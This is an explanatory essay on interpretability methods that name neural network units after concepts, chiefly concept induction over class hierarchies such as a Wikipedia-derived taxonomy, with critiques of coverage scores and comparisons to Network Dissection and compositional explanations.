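# Labelling Neural Network Units with Concepts from Class Hierarchies

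## Units, concepts and class hierarchies

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by computing thousands or billions of intermediate numbers. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers will stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. One of their simpler methods is to name a single number after what makes it go up, so a number that rises when the picture contains a crosswalk is called "crosswalk". The names can come from a list of words, from another AI model, or from a class hierarchy, which is a catalogue of kinds of things where every husky is a dog and every dog is an animal. People who audit language models would like to use the same method for more serious concepts, so they can say that a model has an internal category for fraud or hate speech. Whether a name can support such a statement depends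 a good deal on what we claim about the number by naming it, and on who wrote the catalogue.

A network computes in stages, and each stage is a layer. A layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights that training has set, adds up the products and passes the sums on. A *unit* is one place in a layer where such a sum appears, a single value that anyone with access to the network can read for each input. That value is the unit's *activation* on the input. (Papers on image classifiers usually call units neurons.) Many layers also replace negative sums with zero, so that the activation of unit *j* on input *x* is

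a_j(x) = max(0, w_j · h(x) + b_j),

where h(x) holds the previous layer's values, w_j the unit's weights and b_j a constant. A unit of this sort is either silent, at zero, or active to some degree.

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50V2, a standard image network, to sort photographs into ten scenes, including bathroom, highway, skyscraper and street. It classifies about 86% of validation photographs correctly. The researchers studied the last layer before the ten scene scores, which has 64 units, because late layers tend to respond to things with everyday names, while early ones tend to respond to lines, textures and colours. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. Labelling a unit means giving its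 column a heading. Fourteen of the columns contained only zeros.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), the first write-up of the experiment, reports a highest value of 10.90 in the column for unit 1. The resulting column heading is "cross_walk", although one or two of the photographs with values near the highest seem to show no crosswalk.

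### What a label asserts

Someone who writes "crosswalk" over that column could mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that the unit *responds* to crosswalks, meaning that it activates when the network is given a picture of one. Dalal and colleagues tested this with new photographs from Google Images. Of the 186 photographs returned for the search term "cross_walk", 165 activated unit 1, a target activation rate of 88.7%.

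A stronger interpretation is that the unit responds to little besides the concept in its label. Unit 1 activated for 28.9% of the photographs found by searching for the other units' labels, which is its non-target activation rate. Unit 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), activated for 95.5% of its target photographs, so it has the better label of the two if only target rates are compared. But it also activated for 85.0% of all the other photographs, which means that almost any picture activates it.

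Unit 1 activates on 28.9% of photographs without crosswalks. If one photograph in ten showed a crosswalk, only about a quarter of the unit's activations would come from crosswalks. In information retrieval, that quarter is called the label's precision, and the 88.7% is its recall. Dalal and colleagues complain that researchers have mostly looked at recall when labelling units, and the complaint seems fair.

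The strongest reading is that the network uses the unit as a crosswalk signal, so that changing the activation would change the answer. Neither rate measures this, because Unit 1 could track crosswalks perfectly while the weights after it multiply its value by almost zero. Testing it requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero and checking whether the score for "street" falls.

Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brain cells. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate the sensitivity of a neural response, its specificity and its functionality, which correspond roughly to responding, responding to little else, and use. They define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a feature *s* as

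I(s; r) / H(s),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the part of that uncertainty which the response removes. Specificity is high when the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. The match with activation rates is loose, and the looseness is instructive. A unit that activates for every input has a target activation rate of 100% for any label at all, and a sensitivity of zero. As for functionality, activity can spill over into a brain area that plays no part in handling the feature. The spilled activity then carries information that the brain never uses.

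*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores descriptions of units in language models on responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, which are much the same distinctions as those above. It tests faithfulness by intervening on the unit, multiplying its activation by a range of factors and counting how often the concept then appears in the model's text.

A unit can also seem to respond to one concept when it responds to another that occurs with it. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who looks for the brain's response to ripeness using apples that are red when ripe. The experimenter can't distinguish a response to ripeness from a response to redness without testing apples that stay green when ripe. Unit 1 may have this problem. Some of the photographs that wrongly activated it came from searches for central reservations, roads with cars and fire hydrants, and Dalal and colleagues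 conjecture that other parts of the road triggered it. Perhaps the unit responds to a feature of streets that is also present at crosswalks.

*LINE* (2026), which labels units with the help of a language model, includes a check in which an image generator removes the named object from a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The researchers then measure the unit's activation again. This helps distinguish a response to a crosswalk from a response to the street around it, but it doesn't show what the network does with that response.

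### What a hierarchy adds to a word list

A class hierarchy consists of classes and the relation "is a kind of", which logicians write as ⊑. The relation is transitive, so if husky ⊑ dog and dog ⊑ animal, then husky ⊑ animal. Anything that belongs to a class also belongs to every class above it. A photograph tagged only "husky" therefore also counts as a picture of a dog, a mammal and an animal.

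General classes can therefore be used as labels. Suppose a unit activates for huskies, poodles and Persian cats and stays at zero for cars and chairs. If the only candidates are annotators' tags, the best label is "husky" or "poodle", and either one leaves out most of what activates the unit. The hierarchy adds "animal" as a candidate. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, make this argument against earlier methods, which treated concepts as unrelated. They studied networks trained on labels as specific as "Husky" and "Persian cat". In one of them, VGG-19, a single unit contributed more than any other in its layer to distinguishing animals from everything else, and did the same for vertebrates, mammals and carnivores, although none of these classes appeared in the training labels.

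A researcher can also use the hierarchy to find counter-examples. For a unit labelled "husky", photographs of malamutes are a harder test than photographs of chairs, because malamutes and huskies both sit under "dog". If the unit activates for malamutes too, the label should probably move up to "dog", and the next test is cats. Moving up can make the label too broad. "Animal" applies to every husky in the positive examples, but also to any cat or horse in the negative ones. The right level can be hard to choose. *LINE* labelled one unit "hen", while two other methods had offered labels like "chicken". Photographs of cockerels, which are chickens but not hens, would help decide between them.

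Comparing a concept with its siblings in the class hierarchy helps show whether a unit also responds to similar-looking things. It is less useful for things that often appear together, such as fire hydrants and crosswalks, which are found on the same streets but would not be siblings in any sensible hierarchy.

Many methods label units without using a class hierarchy. CLIP-Dissect, a well-known one, draws its labels from the 20,000 most common English words. Such a list may include both "dog" and "animal", but it doesn't record that a dog is an animal. Dalal and colleagues add that everyday vocabulary is too coarse for gene studies or medical diagnosis. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) labels the units of music classifiers from a flat set of tags such as "soft", "bright" and "melodic". Its search could combine tags, as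 in "soft and melodic", but couldn't move from a tag to a more general one.

Being able to move up the hierarchy does not guarantee general labels. The headings that Dalal and colleagues list for the scene classifier are nearly all names of particular objects, such as night table, fire hydrant and soap dispenser. Neither "furniture" nor "vehicle" appears among them, although the hierarchy used in the search is large.

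### Where the hierarchies come from

WordNet is a database of English words that lexicographers and psychologists at Princeton University began to compile by hand in the 1980s. It groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets and links the sets, mainly by the relation "is a kind of". A word with several meanings gets a separate entry for each. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most image classifiers of the 2010s, took its categories from WordNet, so Wang and colleagues had a ready-made hierarchy over its 1,000 classes.

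The largest hierarchy in this line of work comes from Wikipedia, whose volunteers file articles under categories and categories under broader categories. Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues converted these categories into a class hierarchy in *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*. They used a copy of Wikipedia's database, which in January 2020 held about 49 million pages and 140 million category links, and removed the administrative pages. Each article became an individual, each category a class, and each subcategory link an "is a kind of" link. For instance, Albert Einstein became an individual with 148 categories, including "German inventors".

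The resulting hierarchy contained loops. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" were each listed as the broader category of the other, which would make each category broader than itself, and that is impossible. Sarker and colleagues broke the loops by working down from Wikipedia's top category one level at a time and removing any link that led back up. If B lies under A and E lies under B, a link that would put A under E is removed.

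After this cleaning, 1,860,342 of the 1,901,708 classes remained, a loss of about 2%. But according to the paper's counts, a third of the links between classes and half of those between articles and categories were lost. Sarker and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of information as minimal. They base this on a comparison of 22 classes whose names also occur in two other hierarchies. The surviving parents of those classes do mostly look sensible, but 22 is a very small sample of 1.86 million.

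Some of the surviving links are also not what they claim to be. "German inventors" sits under "Science and technology in Germany", and an inventor is not a kind of technology. Wikipedia's editors file things so that readers can find them, which is a different aim from saying what kind of thing each one is. (Sarker and colleagues concede in a footnote that Wikipedia is "somewhat messy".)

Dalal and colleagues attached photographs to the hierarchy by matching spelling, so a picture in which annotators had tagged a "door" went under the class "door". *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) still relies on exact matches of this kind. But words with the same spelling can have different meanings. In the 22-class comparison, "sound" matched across all three hierarchies, although it is a body of water in one, a kind of document or work in another, and comes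 under "Consciousness" and "Mind" in Wikipedia's. WordNet has a separate entry for each meaning, which avoids this problem if someone picks the right entry.

A large, untidy hierarchy may work better for this purpose than a small, tidy one. Sarker and colleagues compared their Wikipedia hierarchy with SUMO, which has 4,558 expert-curated classes, on five tasks such as finding classes that distinguish photographs of warehouses from photographs of workrooms. They scored each hierarchy by the average share of photographs that the resulting explanations sorted correctly. Wikipedia's hierarchy tied on one task (0.72 each) and won the other four, by the widest margin on warehouses, 0.56 to 0.24. The size of that margin is not very reliable, because the task had 55 photographs of warehouses and only 4 of workrooms. Dalal and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, call their background knowledge "not tightly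 curated" and expect that a better-curated hierarchy would improve the labels.

Specialist hierarchies cover a narrow field carefully. Biologists running the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases began the Gene Ontology in 1998. It organizes terms for what gene products do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they act. A network trained on genetic data would need labels like these, which the most common English words are unlikely to include.

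Each of these catalogues, including the taxonomies of harmful content, reflects the people who made it. WordNet covers what English has words for, Wikipedia's hierarchy covers what volunteers had thought worth a category by January 2020, and the Gene Ontology covers what biologists have already described. A network may sort its inputs differently. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling in language models, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) say the main weakness of any fixed set of concepts is that it may miss anything new the model has learned.

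The concepts missing from a class hierarchy can be ordinary ones, such as how objects look. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) point out that object labels show which objects a unit responds to but not which visual properties drive it. They instead paired units with visual properties that an object hierarchy could not have expressed, such as texture and edges, measured on patches of farm photographs. Of 48,013 pairings, 27.4% held up on new images.

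### Polysemantic units and distributed concepts

A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and car wheels. Whether concepts count as unrelated depends partly on the hierarchy. A unit that responds to huskies and Persian cats is not polysemantic, because "animal" covers both. The lowest class that covers both dogs and car wheels is something like "physical object", which also covers nearly everything the unit does not respond to. No single class therefore works as a label for a polysemantic unit, although "dog or car wheel" might work for this one.

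A *distributed concept* is one that many units represent jointly, though none identifies it alone. Suppose one unit activates for dogs and car wheels, and another for dogs and table lamps. Neither unit alone identifies dogs, but when both are active, the picture very likely contains a dog. In duplication, by contrast, each unit could in principle identify the concept without the other, as with units 22 and 54 of the scene classifier, which were both labelled "skyscraper". A researcher who examines the table one column at a time may miss a distributed concept that several columns together would reveal.

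## Concept induction: deriving a class label from a unit's activations

Dalal and colleagues label a unit by sorting photographs into two groups, those that activate the unit strongly and those that hardly activate it. A program then searches the class hierarchy for a class that fits the first group but not the second. Computer scientists call this kind of search *concept induction*, and it predates its use on neural networks. People who build class hierarchies use it to draft definitions. They give the program some members and non-members of a class, and it searches for a description that separates them, using classes already in the hierarchy.

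### Turning photographs into facts

The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 pictures of scenes in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on the scene names only and kept the object names for labelling units. For the labelling, they used only which named objects appear in each photograph, and ignored the scene and the objects' outlines, sizes and positions. A photograph of a kitchen is therefore linked to the classes of the objects in it, but not to the class "kitchen".

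The program links objects to classes by exact spelling, so an object whose class has a slightly different name in the hierarchy gets no link, and the rest of the procedure treats the image as if it did not contain the object.

The class hierarchy and the facts about the photographs together form a *knowledge base*, K, in a description logic. A *description logic* is a formal language for describing individuals (such as a photograph or a door), classes of individuals, and roles, which connect one individual to another. The only role needed here is *imageContains*. Simple classes combine into class expressions. C ⊓ D is the class of things that are both C and D, C ⊔ D the class of things that are C, D or both, and ¬C the class of things that are not C. ∃R.C is the class of things that the role R connects to some C, so ∃imageContains.Dog is the class of photographs with a dog in them. The symbol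 ⊤, or "Thing", stands for the class of everything.

K *entails* a statement, written K ⊨ E(a), if the statement is true whenever everything in K is true. Suppose K contains

imageContains(photo7, d), Husky(d), Husky ⊑ Dog, Dog ⊑ Animal.

The first statement places d in photograph 7, and the last three together imply that d is an animal, so K entails that photograph 7 belongs to ∃imageContains.Animal. A program that works out these consequences is called a *reasoner*. The links in the hierarchy affect a unit's label only through such inferences.

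### The two piles and the score

For each unit, the researchers take the highest activation it reaches on any of the 1,370 photographs. A photograph is a positive for unit *j* if the activation is at least 80% of that maximum, and a negative if it is at most 20%:

P = {x : a_j(x) ≥ 0.8 · max a_j}

N = {x : a_j(x) ≤ 0.2 · max a_j}

Photographs that activate the unit at between 20% and 80% of its maximum belong to neither pile. Dalal and colleagues describe these two thresholds as their best guess. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of three other divisions. One of them counted every photograph at half the maximum or above as a positive and every other photograph as a negative, so two photographs at 49% and 51% landed in opposite piles. The gap between 20% and 80% avoids that, but the middle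 of the unit's range then has no influence on its label. And if a single photograph with an unusually high activation sets the maximum, very few others will reach 80% of it, which leaves very few positives.

An ideal solution is a class expression E that fits every positive and no negative:

K ⊨ E(p) for all p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for all n in N.

Often there isn't one. The program then ranks the imperfect expressions by their *coverage*, the share of examples that each one sorts correctly:

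coverage(E) = ( |{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}| ) / |P ∪ N|

(In machine learning the usual name for this quantity is accuracy.)

Suppose a unit has four positives and six negatives. Two positives show dogs, two show cats, and the negatives show no animals. "Dog" correctly includes two positives and excludes all six negatives, so its coverage is (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8. "Cat" also gets 0.8. "Animal" correctly includes all four positives and excludes all six negatives, so it gets (4 + 6)/10 = 1.0.

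"Dog or cat" also scores 1.0. A common rule for such ties is to prefer the shorter expression, here "animal", but the ten photographs contain no evidence favoring either label. If one of the six negatives showed a horse, "animal" would drop to 0.9 and "dog or cat" would win.

### Refinement search and ECII

With nearly two million classes, and far more combinations of them, no program can try every expression. DL-Learner, the best-known program for concept induction, narrows the search by *refinement*. It starts from a very general expression, generates variants using a rule called a refinement operator, scores them, keeps the best and refines those in turn. One path might run from ⊤ to ∃imageContains.⊤, then ∃imageContains.Animal, then ∃imageContains.Dog. CELOE, one of DL-Learner's search algorithms, has to call a reasoner each time it scores an expression, and every call is slow with a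 large knowledge base.

Sarker and Hitzler (2018) report in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* that one run of DL-Learner on ADE20K photographs could easily take more than two hours, in a project that needed thousands of runs. They wrote a faster program, ECII, which calls the reasoner once to list every class each object belongs to. It then scores expressions by looking up classes in this list and counting.

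ECII assembles expressions from parts rather than refining them. The smallest part is a clause of the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ), such as "a vehicle that is neither a bus nor a lorry". By default, ECII builds all such clauses with up to three classes, scores them on the objects in the photographs, and keeps the 50 best. It then joins up to three clauses with "or", keeps the best combinations, and puts ∃imageContains in front to get expressions about whole photographs.

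Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on four tasks with ADE20K photographs, using knowledge bases of increasing size. They ran ECII with its default settings. Each accuracy is the share of examples that a program's expressions sorted correctly according to a full reasoner, except in the last row, where the knowledge base was too large to run the reasoner on ECII's results.

| Statements in the knowledge base | DL-Learner, time | DL-Learner, accuracy | ECII, time | ECII, accuracy |
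|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 577 s | 0.926 | 2 s | 0.416 |
| 7,300 | 983 s | 1.000 | 21 s | 0.673 |
| 12,193 | 4,500 s (time limit) | 0.375 | 51 s | 0.937 |
| 47,468 | 4,500 s (time limit) | 0.375 | 116 s | 0.660 (ECII's own estimate) |

On the two smaller tasks, ECII was much faster than DL-Learner but much less accurate. On the two larger ones, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and returned ∃imageContains.⊤, "photographs that contain something". This classifies every photograph as positive, so its accuracy of 0.375 is presumably the proportion of positives. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used ECII in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* because the Wikipedia hierarchy is far larger than any of these knowledge bases.

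ECII gains its speed partly by limiting what it can express. It doesn't look for statements with "only", such as "photographs that contain only furniture". It also requires each example to be a simple star, with the photograph in the middle, its objects around it and no relations among the objects, so it can't express "a lamp on a table". Neither restriction matters much here, since the researchers had already reduced the annotations to lists of objects. Keeping only 50 clauses may be a more serious limitation. ECII can discard a clause that scores poorly alone, even if combining it with another would describe the positives perfectly.

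ECII's quick scoring can also be wrong. In one of Sarker and Hitzler's benchmarks, the task is to describe the people who are guilty in a set of moral cases. DL-Learner found the one-word answer, "guilty". ECII scored its own answers as perfect, but a full reasoner scored them 0.785 on average. One of the better ones was "plan not known, or not careful, or guilty". Sarker and Hitzler attribute the error to the many "or" statements in that knowledge base, which a list of memberships can't capture. A bare class hierarchy has no such statements, so this problem should have little effect when labelling units.

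ECII's most important limitation for general labels is a default setting that discards every class found among both the positives and the negatives. In the example with dogs and cats, a horse in one negative photograph lowers the coverage of "animal" only from 1.0 to 0.9, but the default setting removes "animal" from the search. This rule affects general classes most because they are the most likely to appear on both sides. In the smallest ADE20K task, turning the rule off raised ECII's own estimate of its score from 0.744 to 1.000 and increased the running time from 2 seconds to 24.

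The researchers had probably turned the rule off, at least for the 2023 trial. ECII's results for one unit in that trial included "window", "floor" and "chair". With the rule on, as it is by default, "window" could have appeared only if none of the negative examples contained a window, which is hard to believe of photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and streets.

In their 2026 study of farm photographs, Dalal and colleagues went back to DL-Learner and CELOE. Their knowledge bases held measurements of image patches sorted into intervals, which made them small enough for the slower search, and they limited each run to 60 seconds. Most kinds of measurement produced usable expressions, but for Zernike moments, a set of numbers describing shape, all 7,759 runs that returned a result returned "Thing".

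### How unit 1 became "cross_walk"

Unit 1's highest activation is 10.90, so its positives are the photographs with an activation of 8.72 or more, and its negatives are those with 2.18 or less. ECII took these two sets, the object names and the Wikipedia hierarchy and returned a ranked list of expressions. Dalal and colleagues labelled each unit with its top expression, which for unit 1 was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

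The rest of the list is worth a look. The second expression was "cross_walk" again, and the third was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993. The two piles can't hold more than 1,370 photographs between them, so the difference between crosswalks and bushes comes to one or two photographs. An annotator who forgot to mark a couple of crosswalks could have reversed the order. (New photographs later favoured the crosswalk: 88.7% of crosswalk pictures activated the unit, against 48.1% of the pictures of bushes.)

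The 2023 trial suggests that the top of the list is repetitive because ECII treated names such as "Floor" and "WN_Floor" as separate classes. In that trial, Dalal and colleagues printed ECII's first 50 expressions for a unit, which began with ∃imageContains.WN_Table and went on to include "Floor", "WN_Floor", "WN_Flooring", "Window" and "WN_Window". The prefix presumably marks names that came with ADE20K's WordNet definitions. After the researchers removed the duplicates, the 50 expressions came down to 15 names.

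Some labels have two parts, such as unit 49's "footboard, chain". The comma stands for ⊓, whose meaning here is not quite clear. In the trial, ECII returned ∃imageContains.(WN_Table ⊓ Bed), which Dalal and colleagues took to mean that the picture shows a table and a bed. Strictly, the expression describes a picture containing one object that is both a table and a bed. Their reading would be written ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed. It is the sensible interpretation, but a reader who wants to recompute a two-part label's coverage would need to know which of the two kinds of picture the program counted.

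### Why a high coverage can mean little

A coverage of 0.994 is weak evidence for a label. All 50 active units in the scene classifier have labels with coverage between 0.961 and 1.000, and many of those labels fail on new photographs.

Coverage is hard to interpret because negatives usually far outnumber positives. Suppose a unit has 10 positives and 990 negatives. An expression that is true of no photograph gets every positive wrong and every negative right, so its coverage is (0 + 990)/1,000 = 0.99. In general, this empty expression scores |N| / |P ∪ N|, which depends only on the numbers of positives and negatives. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether a coverage of 0.994 is much better than the empty expression's or hardly better.

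This also affects which labels score highest. If one of the 10 positives shows a rocking horse and no negative does, "rocking horse" scores (1 + 990)/1,000 = 0.991, although it describes only one of the photographs that activate the unit. A class that is true of all 10 positives and also of 20 negatives scores (10 + 970)/1,000 = 0.98. Most people would call this class the better description, since it describes everything that activates the unit strongly and is wrong about only 2% of the rest, but its coverage is lower than that of "rocking horse" and even that of the empty expression.

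Other scores don't have this weakness. The F1 score combines precision (the share of photographs fitting the expression that are positives) with recall (the share of positives that fit the expression):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

"Rocking horse" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. The broader class has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5, and the empty expression has an F1 of 0. Dalal and colleagues used coverage to rank ECII's expressions for the units, but used F1 in a separate study where people judged descriptions of sets of photographs.

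Coverage can be very misleading. ECII labelled unit 60 "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new photographs that the researchers collected by searching for those words activated the unit. Unit 25, "spatula, nuts", also had a coverage of 0.999 and activated for 2.4% of its new photographs. Unit 31, "fire_escape", had the lowest coverage in the table but activated for 77.2% of its new photographs. Unit 60 rarely activates for any photographs from the web, though, and did so for only 1.2% of those collected for other labels. But a unit that rarely activates is likely to have few positives, and a high coverage is easy to reach when there are few positives to cover.

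Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues found the same pattern in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* when they repeated the procedure on a network trained on SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs. One unit's label, "little_bear, cabinet_dresser", had a coverage of 0.96, but none of the new photographs for that label activated the unit.

Missing annotations make the score even less reliable. The formula counts a negative example as correct when K does *not entail* that the expression applies, which is a weaker condition than K entailing that it does not apply. If a negative photograph shows a crosswalk that nobody annotated, the label "cross_walk" is wrongly credited for excluding that photograph. The same omission in a positive photograph wrongly counts against the label. Since most examples are negatives, the undeserved credits may well outnumber the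 undeserved penalties.

This problem has arisen in practice. When Dalal and colleagues wanted to measure how often units activate without their concept, they found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete, so they paid online workers to go through 1,050 photographs and tick every concept on a list that applied. They used the added annotations to check error rates for labels they already had, but did not repeat the search for labels. Their farm study largely avoids the problem because a program computed the measurements for every image patch, without relying on people to notice what was in it.

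### How much the hierarchy contributes

In their tutorial on the method, Dalal and colleagues imagine a unit that activates for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles or pedestrians, and they suggest that concept induction may label it "motor vehicle". However, the real units in the tutorial that seem to respond to vehicles are labelled "cars", "cars" and "car_rear".

A search through the annotators' tags alone could have found most of the published labels. Even labels that look more general, such as "edifice", "crapper" and "plaything", may have come directly from the annotations. They appear to be WordNet synonyms for building, toilet and toy, and ADE20K's object names come with WordNet entries.

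Some labels suggest that the hierarchy lacks useful links. Unit 63 of the scene classifier is labelled "edifice, skyscraper". If K contained the link skyscraper ⊑ edifice, every photograph with a skyscraper would also be a photograph with an edifice, so "skyscraper" alone would have the same coverage and should win the tie because it is shorter. It probably didn't win because the hierarchy has no such link between those two spellings. The third expression for unit 1, "bushes, bush", also suggests a missing link, since the plural and singular are separate classes.

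Several features of the procedure make general labels less likely to be chosen, even where the links exist. Coverage favours a rare object over a broad class when negatives are plentiful, and ECII's default, if it was on, would remove most broad classes before the search began. General labels can also tie with specific ones. If crosswalks are the only road markings that annotators named in these photographs, "crosswalk" and "road marking" apply to exactly the same pictures. Each is a single class, so neither coverage nor length can separate them. We would need other photographs to tell whether the unit responds to crosswalks or to road markings in general.

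One could test what the hierarchy adds by running ECII on the same sets of images with and without the "is a kind of" links and comparing the labels. The published comparisons don't isolate this effect. Sarker and colleagues compared two hierarchies, Wikipedia's and SUMO. CLIP-Dissect uses a plain word list, but it also matches words to images by an entirely different method.

Dalal and colleagues came closest to a run without the hierarchy when they gave the object tags to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked what the positives had that the negatives lacked. GPT-4 had the same positives as ECII, fewer negatives and no class hierarchy. It labelled unit 1 "Street Scene" and gave other units labels such as "Kitchen", "Bathroom" and "Living Room". These are broader than nearly anything ECII found with two million classes to choose from. The test doesn't isolate the effect of removing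 the hierarchy, since GPT-4 had already learned a lot about which things belong together and was prompted to name a "general scenario". But it does show that the tags alone carry enough information for a general label.

People seem to prefer the broader descriptions. In the separate study with sets of photographs, participants compared descriptions of 45 pairs of scenes and preferred GPT-4's to ECII's in 63% of the judgements. For photographs of a bakery, ECII listed objects in the pictures but did not identify the bakery. The researchers had written GPT-4's prompt to elicit concepts like the classes in the middle of ECII's hierarchy.

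## Other ways to match units to concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is an older method that, unlike concept induction, uses the positions of objects in a photograph. It compares the region of each picture that activates a unit with the region that shows a given concept, and labels the unit with the concept that matches best. Later methods either extend this comparison or try to do without the hand-labelled pixels it needs.

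### Overlapping regions

Network Dissection works on convolutional layers, where a unit is a channel, a small detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. For each picture, the channel produces a coarse map of activations. (Methods that need a single activation per picture usually average the map.)

The labelled pixels come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing ones, including ADE20K. They tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, textures and colours. The list has no "is a kind of" links between concepts. It favours specific labels because the researchers excluded 29 names as too general, such as "machine" for a car.

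For each unit *k*, a program finds the threshold that the unit's activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the pictures and marks every pixel above the threshold. If M_k(x) is the set of marked pixels in picture x, and L_c(x) the set of pixels that annotators labelled with concept *c*, the score is their *intersection over union*:

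IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Bau and colleagues score a unit against each concept by comparing the image regions where the unit is strongly active with the regions labelled with the concept. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, and they call the unit a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

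Suppose the dataset has a million pixels, so that a unit has 5,000 marked pixels, and suppose 3,000 of these fall on dogs and 2,000 on cats. If the pictures contain 8,000 dog pixels, the marked and dog regions together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 10,000 pixels, and "dog" scores 3,000/10,000 = 0.30. If they contain 7,000 cat pixels, "cat" scores 2,000/10,000 = 0.20. A class "animal" with 40,000 pixels, including all the dogs and cats, contains every marked pixel but scores only 5,000/40,000 = 0.125.

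The unit therefore gets the label "dog", although "animal" fits everything that activates it strongly. The fixed threshold causes this, because a concept that covers a share *q* of the pixels, where *q* is more than 0.005, can't score above 0.005/*q*. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels therefore can't reach 0.04, however well it fits. (The exact limit varies, because the program skips pictures that have no labels of the relevant kind.) Adding the upper levels of a class hierarchy to Broden would probably change few labels.

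IoU avoids the worst fault of coverage because it ignores pixels outside both regions. A label that applies to nothing therefore scores zero rather than 0.99.

IoU scores are low in practice, even for units chosen as showcase examples. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show units of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. To check the labels, the researchers showed people the 15 highlighted patches that most activated each unit of a smaller network, AlexNet, and compared only units that people could already describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there.

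Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. They replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions in the layer, the mixtures would have matched as many concepts as the original units. The result shows that single units are better candidates for labels than random combinations of them, though it doesn't rule out distributed concepts.

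### Formulas instead of single concepts

In the example above, "dog or cat" would score 0.33, higher than any label on its own. It covers 15,000 pixels, including all 5,000 marked ones. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to find such combinations. The method uses the same labelled pixels and score, but outputs a formula built with AND, OR and NOT.

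There are far too many formulas to try, so Mu and Andreas used *beam search*. The program scores the single concepts and keeps the best ten. It extends each of these with one more concept in every permitted way, again keeps the best ten, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. The program drops any formula outside the best ten, even if one more concept would have made it the best.

The researchers applied this to 512 units of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and listed a pitch, a volleyball court, a baseball field, a tennis court and several similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. A hierarchy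 with a class for sports grounds could have expressed most of this in one label.

Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and 31% included unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful formulas list concepts that seem unrelated. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe vertical rails, which Broden has no label for, so a reader with only the formula would have called this unit polysemantic.

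Higher scores from longer formulas are weak evidence, though. A search that allows up to ten concepts also includes the shorter formulas, so the best score can hardly fall as the limit rises. A fairer test would score the formulas on pictures the search had not used.

Mu and Andreas also tested units by changing the input. One unit that supported the output "swimming hole" had a formula for water that isn't blue. When they coloured the water blue in a photograph, the output of several networks changed to "grotto". They ran a similar test on a small language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units activated when the second sentence contained "nobody". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly predict a contradiction. These results show that the formulas can be used to predict a network's mistakes.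 The edits don't isolate the unit, though, because they may also change the activations of many others.

### What later work found about the formulas

Everything so far describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering program to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. The input is again a set of pictures with labelled pixels.

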